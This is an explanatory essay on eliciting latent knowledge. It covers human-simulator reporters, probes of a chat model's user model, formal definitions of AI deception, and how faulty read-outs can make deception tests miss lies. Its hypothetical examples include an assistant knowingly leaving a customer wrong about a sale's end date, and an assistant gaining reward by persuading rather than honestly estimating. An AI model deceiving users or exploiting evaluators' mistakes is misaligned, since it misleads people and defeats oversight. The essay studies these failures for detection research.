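# Reading an AI system's model of its user: the human-simulator failure of eliciting latent knowledge

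## Reporters, world models and user models

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it represents as true, including facts that its questioners cannot check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* for the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety. "Latent" here means hidden from the questioner. The system may have sensors that the questioner lacks. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) points out that both may instead see the same data, with the system drawing better inferences from it.

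The standard example concerns a diamond in a vault, but a system that talks with people also represents things about those people, and these representations are just as hard to see from outside. They matter for judging whether the system has deceived someone, since deception involves a gap between what the deceiver believes and what the other person ends up believing.

### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues imagine a building, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond with many sensors and actuators. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate all the actuators, so they train an AI system to do it. Its main component is a predictor, which takes the footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions and predicts the footage the camera would record next. People judge samples of predicted footage, another model learns to predict their judgements, and a search procedure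 picks the actions whose predicted footage looks best.

The search selects for footage that looks good, so actions that swap the diamond for a fake, or that make the camera show an untouched room, score as well as actions that stop the thief. Extra cameras help until the search finds actions that fool those too. But the tampering must leave some trace in the predictor's computation, or the predictor could not get the footage right once the camera stopped showing the real room. If the owner could ask the predictor whether the diamond is still there and get an answer based on that trace, the fooled camera would no longer matter.

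A reporter, or read-out, is anything that researchers train to answer questions from a system's internal state. In the SmartVault example, it is a second output attached to the predictor, and it shares all the computation used to work out what is happening. Its training examples come from scenarios simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, such as one where a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious on screen. The labeller is the person or model that supplies the answers for these examples. Researchers hope that a reporter that gets the easy cases right will also answer correctly in cases where no labeller could.

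### Two reporters with the same training score

To show how that hope can fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the labeller both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables connected by arrows, where an arrow means that one variable's probabilities depend on another's value. The predictor's net has nodes for the first part of the video, the actions and the second part of the video, plus many nodes for things in the world. It fixes the first part of the video and the actions at their known values, computes the joint probability of everything else, and outputs a distribution over the second part of the video. The labeller's net is different, with nodes for the things people think about. After seeing the whole video and the list of actions, the labeller works out probabilities for those nodes and answers from the ones the question concerns.

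One possible reporter is the direct translator, whose answers restate what the system represents. It computes the value of each node in the labeller's net from nodes in the predictor's net. For example, the labeller might have a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country", while the predictor has a node for every point in space recording what is there. The translator goes through the points until it finds the diamond, and sets the labeller's node to match. If the diamond is in the robber's pack, the translator reports that it is gone, whatever the camera shows.

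The other is the human simulator, which predicts the answer a person would give based on what that person can see. It takes only the video and the actions from the predictor and reasons about them as the labeller would. If the video shows a diamond on its pedestal and the actions would not look suspicious to a person, it answers that the diamond is safe.

Some notation makes the problem plain. Let $z$ be the predictor's internal state, $v(z)$ the video and actions contained in it, $T$ the translation and $H$ the labeller's inference. The direct translator answers $T(z)$ and the human simulator answers $H(v(z))$. The labels are themselves outputs of $H$. In every scenario easy enough for the labeller to get right,

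$$T(z) = H(v(z)),$$

so the two reporters give the same answers and receive the same loss, the error score that training pushes down. They part ways only in the hard cases, and the training set contains none of those. Nobody can tell from the loss which of the two gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network step by step to reduce it, will arrive at.

Mistakes by the labeller break the tie between the direct translator and the human simulator in the simulator's favour. Suppose a thief palms the diamond, and the labeller misses it and writes "still there". The direct translator answers "gone" and is penalised, while the human simulator answers "still there" and gets full marks. The simulator gains this advantage only if training can pick up the pattern of mistakes, as it can when a labeller always misses sleight of hand but not when one occasionally presses the wrong key at random.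 Friedl and colleagues therefore state the condition in terms of learnable mistakes. They also prefer the broader name "evaluation simulator", since the labels may not come from a person.

Christiano and colleagues mostly set labelling mistakes aside, partly because they see several promising ways to reduce or tolerate them, and partly because the human simulator and an honest reporter fit the training data equally well even when every label is correct. Most of their report proposes ways to break this tie, through richer training data or penalties on the simulator. They concede that no real network reasons with one tidy Bayes net, but argue that a sound training strategy ought to work if a predictor happened to reason that way. They also doubt that a messier predictor would make honest reporting any easier. This argument shows that training could produce a human simulator, but experiments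 are needed to find out how often it does.

### From the vault to the user

Researchers study a real chat assistant through its activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes an input, because it has no labelled diagram of nodes to inspect. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained on activations. It takes a weighted sum of them and turns the result into a probability, such as the probability that the input is a true statement. A decoder is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Both are reporters, and both usually learn from labels that someone has supplied.

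An accurate probe shows only that the information can be recovered from the activations. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tested whether a simpler explanation could account for its probes' results. It used sequences from 40 hidden Markov models, random processes with a hidden state that an observer can only infer from the output, and trained linear probes to recover the probabilities of those hidden states from language models' activations. A network that tracked only the likely next symbol might pass part of such a test, so the experiments included controls for that alternative. The information beyond what next-symbol tracking would explain matched the amount that theory predicted for each process.

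A reporter is supposed to read the system's world model, which is what the system represents as true about its surroundings, including the user. The user model is the part of the world model that represents the user's traits, knowledge, intentions and beliefs. These definitions don't settle what it takes for a network to "know" something, and Christiano and colleagues offer no formal definition. One sign they look for is a feature of the computation that reliably tracks the fact in question and lowers the network's loss by doing so.

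A user might mention overdue rent and a second job, then ask a chat assistant how to get to Hawaii. The assistant may well have estimated the user's income, even though the user never stated it. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, found such estimates in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an early open chat model from Meta. They generated thousands of conversations in which language models played users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status, and trained linear probes to recover the assigned trait from the chat model's activations. On conversations held back from training, the best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the trait.

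Chen and colleagues then tested whether changing the user model changed the chatbot's answers. For each trait, they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, shifted the activations towards one value or its opposite, and had GPT-4 judge which answer went with which kind of user. With the probes that worked best for changing the answers, GPT-4 matched them correctly for 93% to 100% of the questions. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After they set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said that no direct flights were available.

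The second experiment matters more than the first because it shows that the chat model's answers depend on what it represents about the user. But the evidence is limited because the users were fictional, the model is old, and all four traits are demographic. A representation of someone's income is simpler than a representation of their beliefs about flights.

### Deception, and whose picture of the user counts

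Ward, Belardinelli, Toni and Everitt gave a definition of deception for AI systems in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). As Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it, to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that the deceiver does not hold. More exactly, a system $S$ deceives a target $T$ about a proposition $\phi$ if three conditions hold:

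- $S$ intentionally causes $T$'s decision;
- $T$ believes $\phi$, and $\phi$ is false;
- $S$ does not believe $\phi$.

The definition ties belief and intention to behaviour. An agent believes $\phi$ if it acts as though it had observed that $\phi$ is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that $\phi$ is false. Roughly, it intends an outcome if it chose one policy over another because of that outcome, and so would have been content with the other policy had the outcome been guaranteed anyway.

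Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a small game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It chooses to defend or retreat. An opponent sees this choice and wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller earns 2 points for escaping attack and 1 for acting according to its type, which for a weak signaller means retreating. In the equilibrium they describe, the signaller always defends, and the opponent would attack only if it retreated. A weak signaller gets 2 points by bluffing but would get only 1 by retreating and being attacked. If the opponent were certain not to attack, the weak signaller would retreat and get 3 points, so it bluffs to prevent the attack. The opponent also acts on the false belief that the signaller is strong, so the bluff counts as deception.

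In the game, a program can verify all this by checking every possible setting, because it has access to the opponent's policy. In a conversation, it has no such access to the user. In the Hawaii flights example, showing deception takes more than the false statement. One would have to establish that the chat model represented direct flights as available, that the user came to believe there were none, and that the model gave its answer in order to produce that belief. Establishing the first requires reading the world model. Establishing the second requires some reference for what the user believes, and nobody can rerun the user under two different observations to find out.

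To learn what the user believes, an investigator could ask the user or have a labeller guess from the transcript. A third option is to use the system's own user model, which has two advantages. If the system has one, it exists before anyone decides to investigate. The system also acts on it. Chen and colleagues changed the answers by changing the user model, while the real user's state of mind can affect an answer only through what the system has picked up about it. Using the user model as the reference changes the definition, because the second condition as written concerns what the target really believes, and the original tests look only at behaviour, not internal states.

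The obvious objection is that user models can be wrong. Suppose an assistant mistakes a parent for a nurse and says that a painkiller is safe at a certain dose, leaving out a warning that any nurse would know. The parent concludes that the dose is safe for a small child. This dangerous false belief does not appear in the user model, because the model represents a nurse who knows about the warning.

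This objection is decisive for anyone concerned with harm, and some definitions of deception focus on harm. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) defines deception by whether a system's signals lead the receiver to false beliefs and to actions that benefit the system, whatever the system's intentions. By contrast, the standard philosophical view, as summarised in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), is that deception requires an intention or goal as well as a false belief, so one can mislead without deceiving. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), which adapts the definition by Ward et al., likewise excludes hallucinations and bugs. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) distinguishes a model that repeats a common misconception because its training data favoured it from one that selects a false statement because of its expected misleading effect.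 That expectation depends on the system's model of its user. The assistant that mistook a parent for a nurse did not predict a false belief, so it could not have chosen its words to produce one.

The reverse case favours the user model even more clearly. A system might lie and represent the user as believing the lie when the user has seen through it. A survey of users would find no false belief, and the second condition, read literally, would fail. The user model would still show the attempt, which is presumably what an overseer most wants to know about. It seems reasonable, then, to use the user model to judge intent and to check with actual people to judge harm, since finding no intent to deceive does not rule out harm.

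This argument assumes that the system has a fairly stable model of the user. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that language models' beliefs are unstable and depend far more on context than those of people or animals, and that it is hard to tell a real change of belief from role-play. A reading of the user model may therefore no longer be accurate a few messages later. Even a stable user model can be read only through a reporter, which someone has to train on labels about what users believe.

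## How a read-out of the user's beliefs can report the wrong thing

Training a read-out of what a system thinks its user believes requires labels. Friedl and colleagues point out that developers cannot base training feedback directly on anything they do not observe, which may include an AI system's beliefs. The system's estimate of its user's belief is one such hidden belief, so the labels have to record a substitute that usually matches it, such as what the user says when asked or what a labeller infers from the transcript. A read-out can then score well by learning to report the substitute, or anything else that usually agrees with it, instead of the system's estimate.

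### Five quantities that usually agree

An invented conversation shows how much these things can differ. A customer tells a shop's chat assistant that she gets paid on Saturday and that her sister says the sale runs until Sunday. She asks whether she should hurry. The assistant's instructions list Friday as the last day, but it replies that there is no rush. The shop has since moved the last day forward to Thursday without updating the instructions. The customer suspects that her sister is wrong by a day and privately expects the sale to end on Saturday. A labeller who later reads the transcript concludes from her question that she has no idea when the sale ends.

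| Quantity | Last day of the sale |
|---|---|
| The truth | Thursday |
| The system's view (what the system takes to be true) | Friday |
| The system's estimate (what the system takes the user to believe) | Sunday |
| The user's actual belief | Saturday |
| The labeller's conclusion about the user's belief | No view |

A read-out of the user's beliefs should return only the system's estimate, Sunday. The example uses a date so that all five answers can differ. For a claim $X$ such as "the sale will still be on this weekend", the only answers are true, false and no view, so some of the five must be the same.

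Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it gives the value that the system's own model makes most probable. "Thursday" would be truthful and "Friday" would be honest. A read-out that returned the truth instead of the system's view would make an honest mistake look like a lie. For this reason, *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that a falsehood detector should look only for known falsehoods, where a model believes one thing and states the opposite. The truth is still a tempting label for the system's view, because researchers can look it up. *(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?* (2025), for example, describes one probe trained on the correct answers in its dataset and another trained on the beliefs assigned to simulated users.

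All this assumes that the system has a settled view to report. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026) tested language models against four criteria for belief that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed. Large models did well on two of them. Their activations tracked the truth closely, and pushing the activations along a probe's direction reliably changed the models' later behaviour. But the models' beliefs were only moderately coherent.

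A system's view can also change with its instructions. In an experiment described in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, researchers used the instructions to tell Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different AI model. They found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim, and concluded that the instructions had changed its belief about its own identity. Anyone who judged these answers against Gemini's view in an earlier conversation would have marked them as lies. Researchers therefore need to read the system's view and its estimate of the user's belief from the same conversation.

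In the sale example, the customer kept her doubts to herself, so the system's estimate of her belief differs from her actual belief. The system's intent should be judged by its estimate. This is consistent with how Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, defines strategic deception, as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* reserves the term "tactical deception" for actions that an agent takes because of their effect on another's mental state. It contrasts this with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog might be modelling its owner's beliefs, or it might only have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at an obviously sceptical owner, that suggests a learned habit, because a dog that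 tracked its owner's beliefs would presumably try something else.

### Two ways to track the world model

Since the user is part of the world, a read-out of the user's beliefs ought to track the system's world model. But that description fits both a read-out that works and one that has failed. Write $X$ for the matter in question, $B$ for the user's belief about it, $o$ for the conversation and $P_S$ for the probabilities that the system assigns. Friedl and colleagues define honesty for questions about any variable in the environment, and the user's belief can be one of those variables. Their definition then gives an honest answer to each of two questions:

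$$w = \arg\max_x P_S(X = x \mid o), \qquad u = \arg\max_b P_S(B = b \mid o).$$

The first, $w$, is the system's view, and the second, $u$, is its estimate of the user's belief. A read-out that returns $u$ when someone asks about the user is faithful because it tracks the part of the world model that concerns the user. A read-out that returns $w$ also reads the world model but reports the wrong part. For example, when someone asks what the customer believes, it returns the system's own view, "Friday".

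The two are hard to tell apart partly because a sensible estimate of someone's belief depends on one's own view of the facts:

$$P_S(B = b \mid o) = \sum_x P_S(B = b \mid X = x, o)\, P_S(X = x \mid o).$$

The first factor in the sum is the probability that the user believes $b$ if the truth is $x$. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that the sale ends on Friday, and the customer has just read the sign on the shop door. If the assistant thinks such customers are 95% likely to know the right day, whichever day it is, it should put at least 85% on her believing that the sale ends on Friday. If new instructions changed its view to Thursday, its estimate of her belief should change too, and a faithful read-out would reflect that change. So a user read-out moving with the system's view does not prove that the read-out is wrong. The useful test cases are conversations in which the system has reason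 to think the user is mistaken, as it does after the sister's remark.

The system's view of the world can also depend on the user's beliefs, because what a user says is evidence about the world. If the user is the shop's manager and mentions that the sale now ends on Thursday, the assistant may well adopt that date. A world read-out that returns "Thursday" could then correctly report the system's view, even though it matches the user's.

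### Three wrong answers

In an own-view error, someone asks what the user believes and the read-out returns what the system itself takes to be true. In the sale example, it returns "Friday" instead of "Sunday". In a user-view error, someone asks what the system takes to be true and the read-out returns what the system thinks the user believes, so it answers "Sunday" instead of "Friday". A labeller simulator predicts what the labeller would conclude about the user from the transcript, so when asked what the customer believes, it answers that she has no view.

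These three names are labels used in this reference. The claim that training could produce each of them for questions about users is an inference made here, building on the two reporters that Christiano and colleagues described for the SmartVault. The labeller simulator is the closest to existing theory, since Friedl and colleagues already allow the simulated evaluator to be something other than a person, and their argument isn't limited to questions about diamonds or the weather.

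An own-view error, in which the read-out reports the system's view instead of the user's belief, becomes likely when most users in the training conversations know the relevant facts. The system's view then matches the label almost every time. That view may also be easier to find in the activations than the estimate of the user's belief, because more tasks depend on the system's view of a fact than on a particular user's opinion of it. This is a guess about networks in general and could easily be wrong for a particular model.

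The user-view error is the one that most resembles the original human simulator. People supply the labels for a world read-out, and if they see only what the user sees, they will tend to make the user's mistakes. Christiano and colleagues note that a predictor already needs a good model of human behaviour, and that a reporter could plausibly reuse this model instead of building its own. In a chat assistant, the user model is an obvious candidate for reuse. A user-view read-out and a human simulator then give the same answers until the labeller learns something the user does not know. In the sale example, a labeller who had read the assistant's instructions would write "Friday", and a read-out that returned "Sunday" would be penalised.

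### The system's own model of a person

For questions about the world, researchers want to prevent a read-out from simulating a person. Christiano and colleagues distinguish the direct translator, which gives what the labeller should believe, from the human simulator, which gives what the labeller would believe. But someone who asks what the user believes wants to know what she would believe given what she has seen and heard. A read-out makes an own-view error if it instead returns what she should believe given everything the system represents.

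The reversal, which is again an inference, affects some proposals for detecting human simulators. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* includes a suggestion to look for similarities between a reporter and a model known to predict human behaviour, for instance by training an auxiliary model to predict a person's behaviour from the reporter's activations. In the SmartVault, success would be a warning sign that the reporter is a human simulator. But a faithful read-out of the customer's beliefs would probably set off the same warning, because anyone who knows that she expects the sale to run until Sunday can predict that she will wait until she is paid on Saturday.

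A read-out of the user's beliefs needs a model of a person, and it matters whose model it uses. Christiano and colleagues consider a reporter that reuses the predictor's model of people and one that models people on its own. For their purposes, the two behave similarly in most respects, but they differ on questions about the user. Reusing the system's estimate of this user's beliefs gives the right answer, while building a fresh estimate from the transcript may give an answer unrelated to the system's estimate. Reusing the system's model of people doesn't guarantee the right answer, however, because a read-out could also use the system's general knowledge of people to predict the labeller.

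Suppose a shop's system pastes the same notice into every reply and forms no estimate of what any customer believes. A faithful read-out would report nothing. A labeller simulator would still report that one customer expects the sale to end on Sunday and that another has no view, and these answers might look perceptive. This is a particular worry with decoders, because a language model that can recover the conversation from the activations can itself infer what the people in it believe.

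*Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* defines the user model in a way that guards against this. The features it extracts from a model's activations must both correlate with the user's attribute and causally mediate the model's responses. A labeller simulator could satisfy the first condition but not the second, because an estimate that exists only inside the read-out cannot affect what the system says. The paper also explains that the system's own estimate matters for deception, because a language model that keeps track of what a user knows might give incorrect answers to users who are unlikely to check them.

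A read-out that simulates the labeller can still be closer to the truth about the user than a faithful one. When an assistant mistakes a parent for a nurse, a careful labeller may notice that the parent holds a false belief that the assistant's user model lacks. A read-out that copied this labeller would help to find harm, but not to judge intent.

### How the wrong read-out can win on score

As an invented example, suppose there are 1,000 conversations, each about one claim that the user either believes or disbelieves. The system's own view of the claim matches its estimate of the user's belief in 950 conversations and differs in 50. If every label matches that estimate, a faithful read-out scores 100%. A read-out that reports the system's own view gets the 50 wrong and scores 95%, which would not look like a failure compared with the accuracy of the probes that Chen and colleagues trained.

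Now suppose that in 30 of the 50, the labellers wrongly credit the user with the system's view. The faithful read-out disagrees with those 30 labels and scores 97%. The own-view read-out matches them, misses only the other 20, and scores 98%. More generally, if the view and the estimate differ in $d$ conversations out of $N$, and the labellers make this mistake in $k$ of them, the scores are

$$\text{faithful} = 1 - \frac{k}{N}, \qquad \text{own-view} = 1 - \frac{d - k}{N}.$$

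The two read-outs tie when $k = d/2$, which here means 25 mistakes and a score of 97.5% each. With more mistakes, the own-view read-out scores higher. The total number of conversations does not affect which one scores higher, so collecting thousands more in which the user is right would not help.

In this example, 97% of the labels are correct, and the problem is where the mistakes fall. If the labellers made 30 mistakes at random among the 1,000 conversations, only one or two would typically be in the 50 that matter, and the faithful read-out would stay well ahead.

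| Read-out | No labelling mistakes | 30 mistakes, all among the 50 | 30 mistakes at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 100% | 97% | 97% |
| Own-view | 95% | 98% | about 92% |
| Labeller simulator | 100% | up to 100% | about 97% |

The labeller simulator does at least as well as the others in every column. It reaches 100% in the middle column only if the labellers' mistakes follow a pattern that training can pick up, which is the condition that Friedl and colleagues place on labelling errors. A labeller simulator scores higher than a faithful read-out once there is a single mistake it can predict, whereas an own-view read-out does so only when the labellers get more than half of the disagreements wrong.

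Christiano and colleagues argue that a training method that favours the honest reporter when the labels are perfect would still favour it with some small amount of label error. They add that a learner that needs only 10,000 examples can tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. Labellers who misjudge 30 users in 1,000 are far above that rate.

Labellers could plausibly make the kind of mistake that favours the own-view read-out. A person who reads a confident explanation followed by "thanks" may assume that the user understood and accepted it. A language model used as a labeller may not reliably acknowledge a user's incorrect beliefs, according to research described in Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025). Such a labeller would make mistakes mainly in conversations where the user is mistaken. If it shares the system's view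 of the facts, those are the conversations where the system's own view differs from its estimate of the user's beliefs.

But the weakness seems to depend on wording. *Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?* tested 9 language models on 18 ways of expressing a belief and found that the problem was much smaller or absent with some phrasings. This is reassuring about how accurate the labels are on average. However, if a labelling model misses false beliefs only when users phrase them in certain ways, a read-out trained on its labels could learn to miss them in the same cases.

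### What each error does to a test for deception

Someone with a world read-out and a user read-out can compare them to look for deception. Let $\phi$ be something the system has said or implied, such as that the sale will still be on at the weekend. The test raises a flag if the user read-out shows that the user believes $\phi$ and the world read-out shows that the system takes $\phi$ to be false. These two conditions correspond to parts of the definition by Ward and colleagues, except that the test uses the system's estimate of the user's belief instead of the actual belief. The test does not check intention or whether $\phi$ is actually false.

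A flag is therefore only a reason to look more closely. The customer already believed the sale ran until Sunday when the conversation began. An assistant that failed to correct her because it misread her question would produce the same gap as one that left her mistaken so that she would miss the sale. Comparing the estimate before and after a reply would show whether the reply changed anything, but an assistant can also deceive by deliberately leaving a false belief in place. Telling a misreading from deception takes further evidence, such as whether the assistant would have answered differently if it had represented the customer as knowing the right date.

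In the sale example, the test works when both read-outs are faithful. The world read-out returns "Friday", the user read-out returns "Sunday", and the test flags the difference. If the user read-out makes an own-view error, both return "Friday", so there is no difference to flag and the customer seems well informed. If the world read-out makes a user-view error, both return "Sunday", and the assistant seems to have innocently shared the customer's misunderstanding.

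If both errors occur together, the read-outs differ again, but with their answers swapped. The world read-out returns "Sunday" and the user read-out returns "Friday". A test for any difference would flag this, though for the wrong reason. The test described above would not, because it checks which read-out contains the false belief.

Suppose the system in the worked example then attempts 100 deceptions. Each time, it judges that a claim is false and that the user has come to believe it. If the world read-out works properly, the test flags all 100 with the faithful user read-out and none with the own-view read-out. Yet the own-view read-out scored higher on the flawed labels, 98% to 97%, so anyone choosing by those scores would have picked the read-out that catches no deceptions. It misses them all because every attempted deception falls in the small class of conversations where the system's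 own view differs from its estimate of the user's view, and the own-view read-out is wrong in all of these. This explanation is an inference, not an experimental result.

A labeller simulator can misreport where the user's beliefs differ from the system's. If the labellers credited deceived users with the system's view as often as they did in the worked example, in 30 cases out of 50, the test would flag only 40 of the 100 deceptions. The test could also raise false alarms. Suppose the customer sarcastically answers "no rush at all, I'm sure". The assistant may represent her as having seen through the lie, while a labeller who takes her words at face value concludes that she has fallen for it. The test would then report a false belief that the system does not attribute to her. The missed cases are probably the more serious problem, since a system that deceives people skilfully will leave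 few signs in the transcript, which is all the labeller has.

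## What has been proved about training honest answers

Friedl and colleagues formalized the worry about human simulators and proved theorems about any AI system that learns to answer questions from feedback. The theorems cover hidden variables in general, and one of the main examples is whether a piece of code is correct. A user's belief is also a hidden variable, so the theorems can be applied to it, although some of their assumptions are then harder to defend.

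### Causal influence diagrams

The theorems are about causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with added nodes for an agent's decisions and for its utilities, the scores it tries to maximise. The other nodes stand for things in the environment. An arrow into a decision comes from something the agent observes before deciding.

In the code example, an AI system reads a snippet and predicts whether it is correct. The diagram has a node $Y$ for whether the snippet is correct, a decision $D$ for the system's answer, a node $E$ for an engineer's verdict, and a utility $U$, which is 1 if $D$ matches $E$ and 0 otherwise. If the snippet is simple, the engineer can tell whether it works, so an arrow runs from $Y$ to $E$. If the snippet has a subtle fault, the engineer can judge it only by how it looks.

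Friedl and colleagues call a variable observable if the developers can see its value and latent if they cannot. The score can depend only on observable variables. So with the subtle fault, the system gets the point for matching the engineer's verdict, regardless of what the code actually does.

In this framework, a policy is a rule for what to answer given what the agent observes. An agent supplies a policy for each change to the environment, such as a switch from simple snippets to devious ones. It is robustly capable on a range of environments if its policy for each one earns the highest possible expected score there.

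### When honest answers are true

An honest answer gives the system's best guess, which can be false because the system lacks information or because its model of the world is wrong. Friedl and colleagues illustrate both with a football referee who relies on linesmen to judge offside. In the first case, the linesmen are right 99% of the time, so a referee who trusts them will occasionally make an honest mistake. In the second, the linesmen are always right, but the referee wrongly suspects them of taking bribes and makes an honest mistake when he overrules them.

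Theorem 4.1 gives conditions that rule out both mistakes. If the agent's observations always determine the true value of $Y$ and its capability exceeds some threshold, its best guesses are always correct, so the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones.

The proof relies on a result from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024). An agent's regret is the expected score it loses compared with the best possible policy. Richens and Everitt showed that an agent whose regret stays low under a large set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximately correct causal model of it. To prove this, they mix different changes in varying proportions and look for the proportions at which the agent's best decision switches. Anyone who could query the agent this way could calculate the environment's probabilities from these switching points and so rebuild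 the causal model.

For small regret $\delta$, the errors in the rebuilt model grow in proportion to $\delta$. If the observations $o$ settle that $Y$ has the value $y^*$, Friedl and colleagues can therefore show that the agent's own probability for $y^*$ satisfies

$$P_A(Y = y^* \mid o) \geq 1 - c\,\delta,$$

where $c$ is a constant that depends on the environment. Once $c\,\delta$ falls below one half, the agent considers $y^*$ more probable than any alternative, and its honest answer is true.

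The result holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as a variable that changes the spread of the scores but never their average, and so never affects which decision is best.

### How feedback can produce a simulator

Theorem 5.1 covers an evaluator who makes learnable mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if the most likely verdict, given what the agent observes, differs from the most likely truth:

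$$\arg\max_y P(E = y \mid o) \neq \arg\max_y P(Y = y \mid o).$$

Friedl and colleagues prove that if the engineer's mistakes are learnable, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. Occasional random slips do not count as learnable, because the correct verdict is still the most likely one. The agent scores best by giving the verdict the engineer is most likely to reach. When it sees a kind of bug that the engineer always misses, it answers "correct" even though "faulty" is more probable under its own model.

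The theorem's claim about "every" robustly capable agent depends largely on how it defines capability. The flawed evaluator sets the score, so an honest agent loses points on the evaluator's bugs and no longer counts as robustly capable. In practice, training rarely reaches the highest possible score, and if the bug is rare, honesty lowers the score very little. The theorem shows which behavior the feedback favors, but training may not have fully produced that behavior in a particular system.

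Theorem 5.2 covers the case where the engineer judges every training snippet correctly but would misjudge some snippets outside the training set. As with the two SmartVault reporters, training cannot separate the goal of giving the true answer from the goal of matching the engineer, because the same policies are optimal for both. An agent with the second goal is dishonest only on the snippets that the engineer would misjudge. If the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, it may produce such an agent.

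This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal its developers didn't intend. The theorem shows that this can happen but doesn't give a probability, so a developer might train honest agents a thousand times in a row without contradicting it.

### Putting the user's belief in place of the code

Suppose a programmer asks an assistant to check a function, reads the reply and moves on. Let $B$ be whether the programmer now believes that the function works. An honest answer about $B$ is the system's best guess about the programmer's belief. A labeller reads the transcript, and the labeller's conclusion replaces the engineer's verdict $E$. The theorems apply when $B$ is hidden from the labeller, provided that their other assumptions hold. This is an inference from the general results.

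Theorem 4.1 is less useful for questions about users, because a transcript seldom shows for certain what someone believes. Even an extremely capable system will sometimes give honest answers about users that are false. Labels that recorded users' actual beliefs would still reward honesty. With such labels, if the system is 70% confident that the programmer trusts the function, answering "yes" earns 0.7 points on average and answering "no" earns 0.3. However, Friedl and colleagues' definition of honesty ignores the degree of confidence, so a system that is 51% sure gives the same answer as one that is 99% sure. This loses more information when the question is about a person's state of mind than when the answer is almost certain.

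Theorem 5.1 applies if the labeller treats every "thanks" as a sign that the user is convinced. A robustly capable system then answers that the programmer trusts the function even when doubt is more likely according to its own model. Such a system is the labeller simulator, which won in the worked example of 1,000 conversations once it could predict a single mistake by the labeller. Theorem 5.2 applies if every training conversation is with a user who states their beliefs openly. The labels are then perfect, but the system may still have learned to predict the labeller, in which case it will give wrong answers about users who don't voice their doubts.

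These substitutions inherit a restriction from Richens and Everitt, whose result guarantees an accurate model only of variables that affect the agent's score. A system rewarded only for correct verdicts on code need not represent what the programmer thinks, but one rewarded by the programmer's ratings has more reason to, because the programmer's beliefs about the code affect those ratings.

Their proof also assumes that the agent's decision does not change the parts of the environment that affect its score. This assumption holds for a read-out that answers a researcher privately, but not for a chat assistant, whose replies change what users believe. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extended the result to agents whose actions affect their environment, though Friedl and colleagues call this a partial generalisation.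 Theorem 5.2 does not need this assumption because its proof only requires that a simulator with a perfect training score exists.

A newer theorem suggests that a system may have more need to model how its user will respond in long conversations. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) limits average regret instead of worst-case regret, and its guarantee becomes tighter as goals require more steps. For single-step goals, an agent can do well without an accurate world model. An assistant judged only on its next reply may therefore manage with crude habits, such as reassuring anyone who sounds worried.

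### When the user is the evaluator

The labeller could be the programmer. Someone who is asked "do you think this function works?" can usually observe the belief in question, which the engineer could not do with the hidden fault. If the verdict always equals the belief, so that $E = B$, then

$$\arg\max_b P(E = b \mid o) = \arg\max_b P(B = b \mid o),$$

and predicting the evaluator gives the same answer as honestly reporting the system's best guess about the user. The evaluator makes no mistakes outside training either, so Theorem 5.2 has nothing to work with. For these beliefs, the human simulator is harmless. Nothing comparable is available for the diamond in the vault, because its owner cannot find out where it is by introspection.

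This escape works only if $E$ is what the user believes, rather than what the user is willing to say. A programmer who is embarrassed to admit confusion may say that everything is clear, and a system trained on such answers will learn to predict the polite reply. Asking users directly might fix this, but even a perfectly candid user would be unaware of some of their own beliefs.

One kind is a belief the user has not noticed. The programmer may be assuming, without having thought about it, that the function will never receive an empty list. If a researcher asks, the programmer thinks about it for the first time and may report a belief formed only in response to the question.

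A system that chooses a misleading reply because of its effect has to estimate what the user will believe after reading it. The user cannot observe that belief in advance, and can later report it only for the reply the system sent. Judging the system's intent may also require knowing what the user would have believed after a different reply.

A more awkward case is a belief that the system itself changes. Suppose the assistant says "you think the function works" and earns a point if the programmer agrees. It can earn the point by estimating the belief correctly or by persuading the programmer. If the programmer had doubts and the statement removes them, the programmer will sincerely agree, and the assistant will earn the point for an answer that was false when it gave it.

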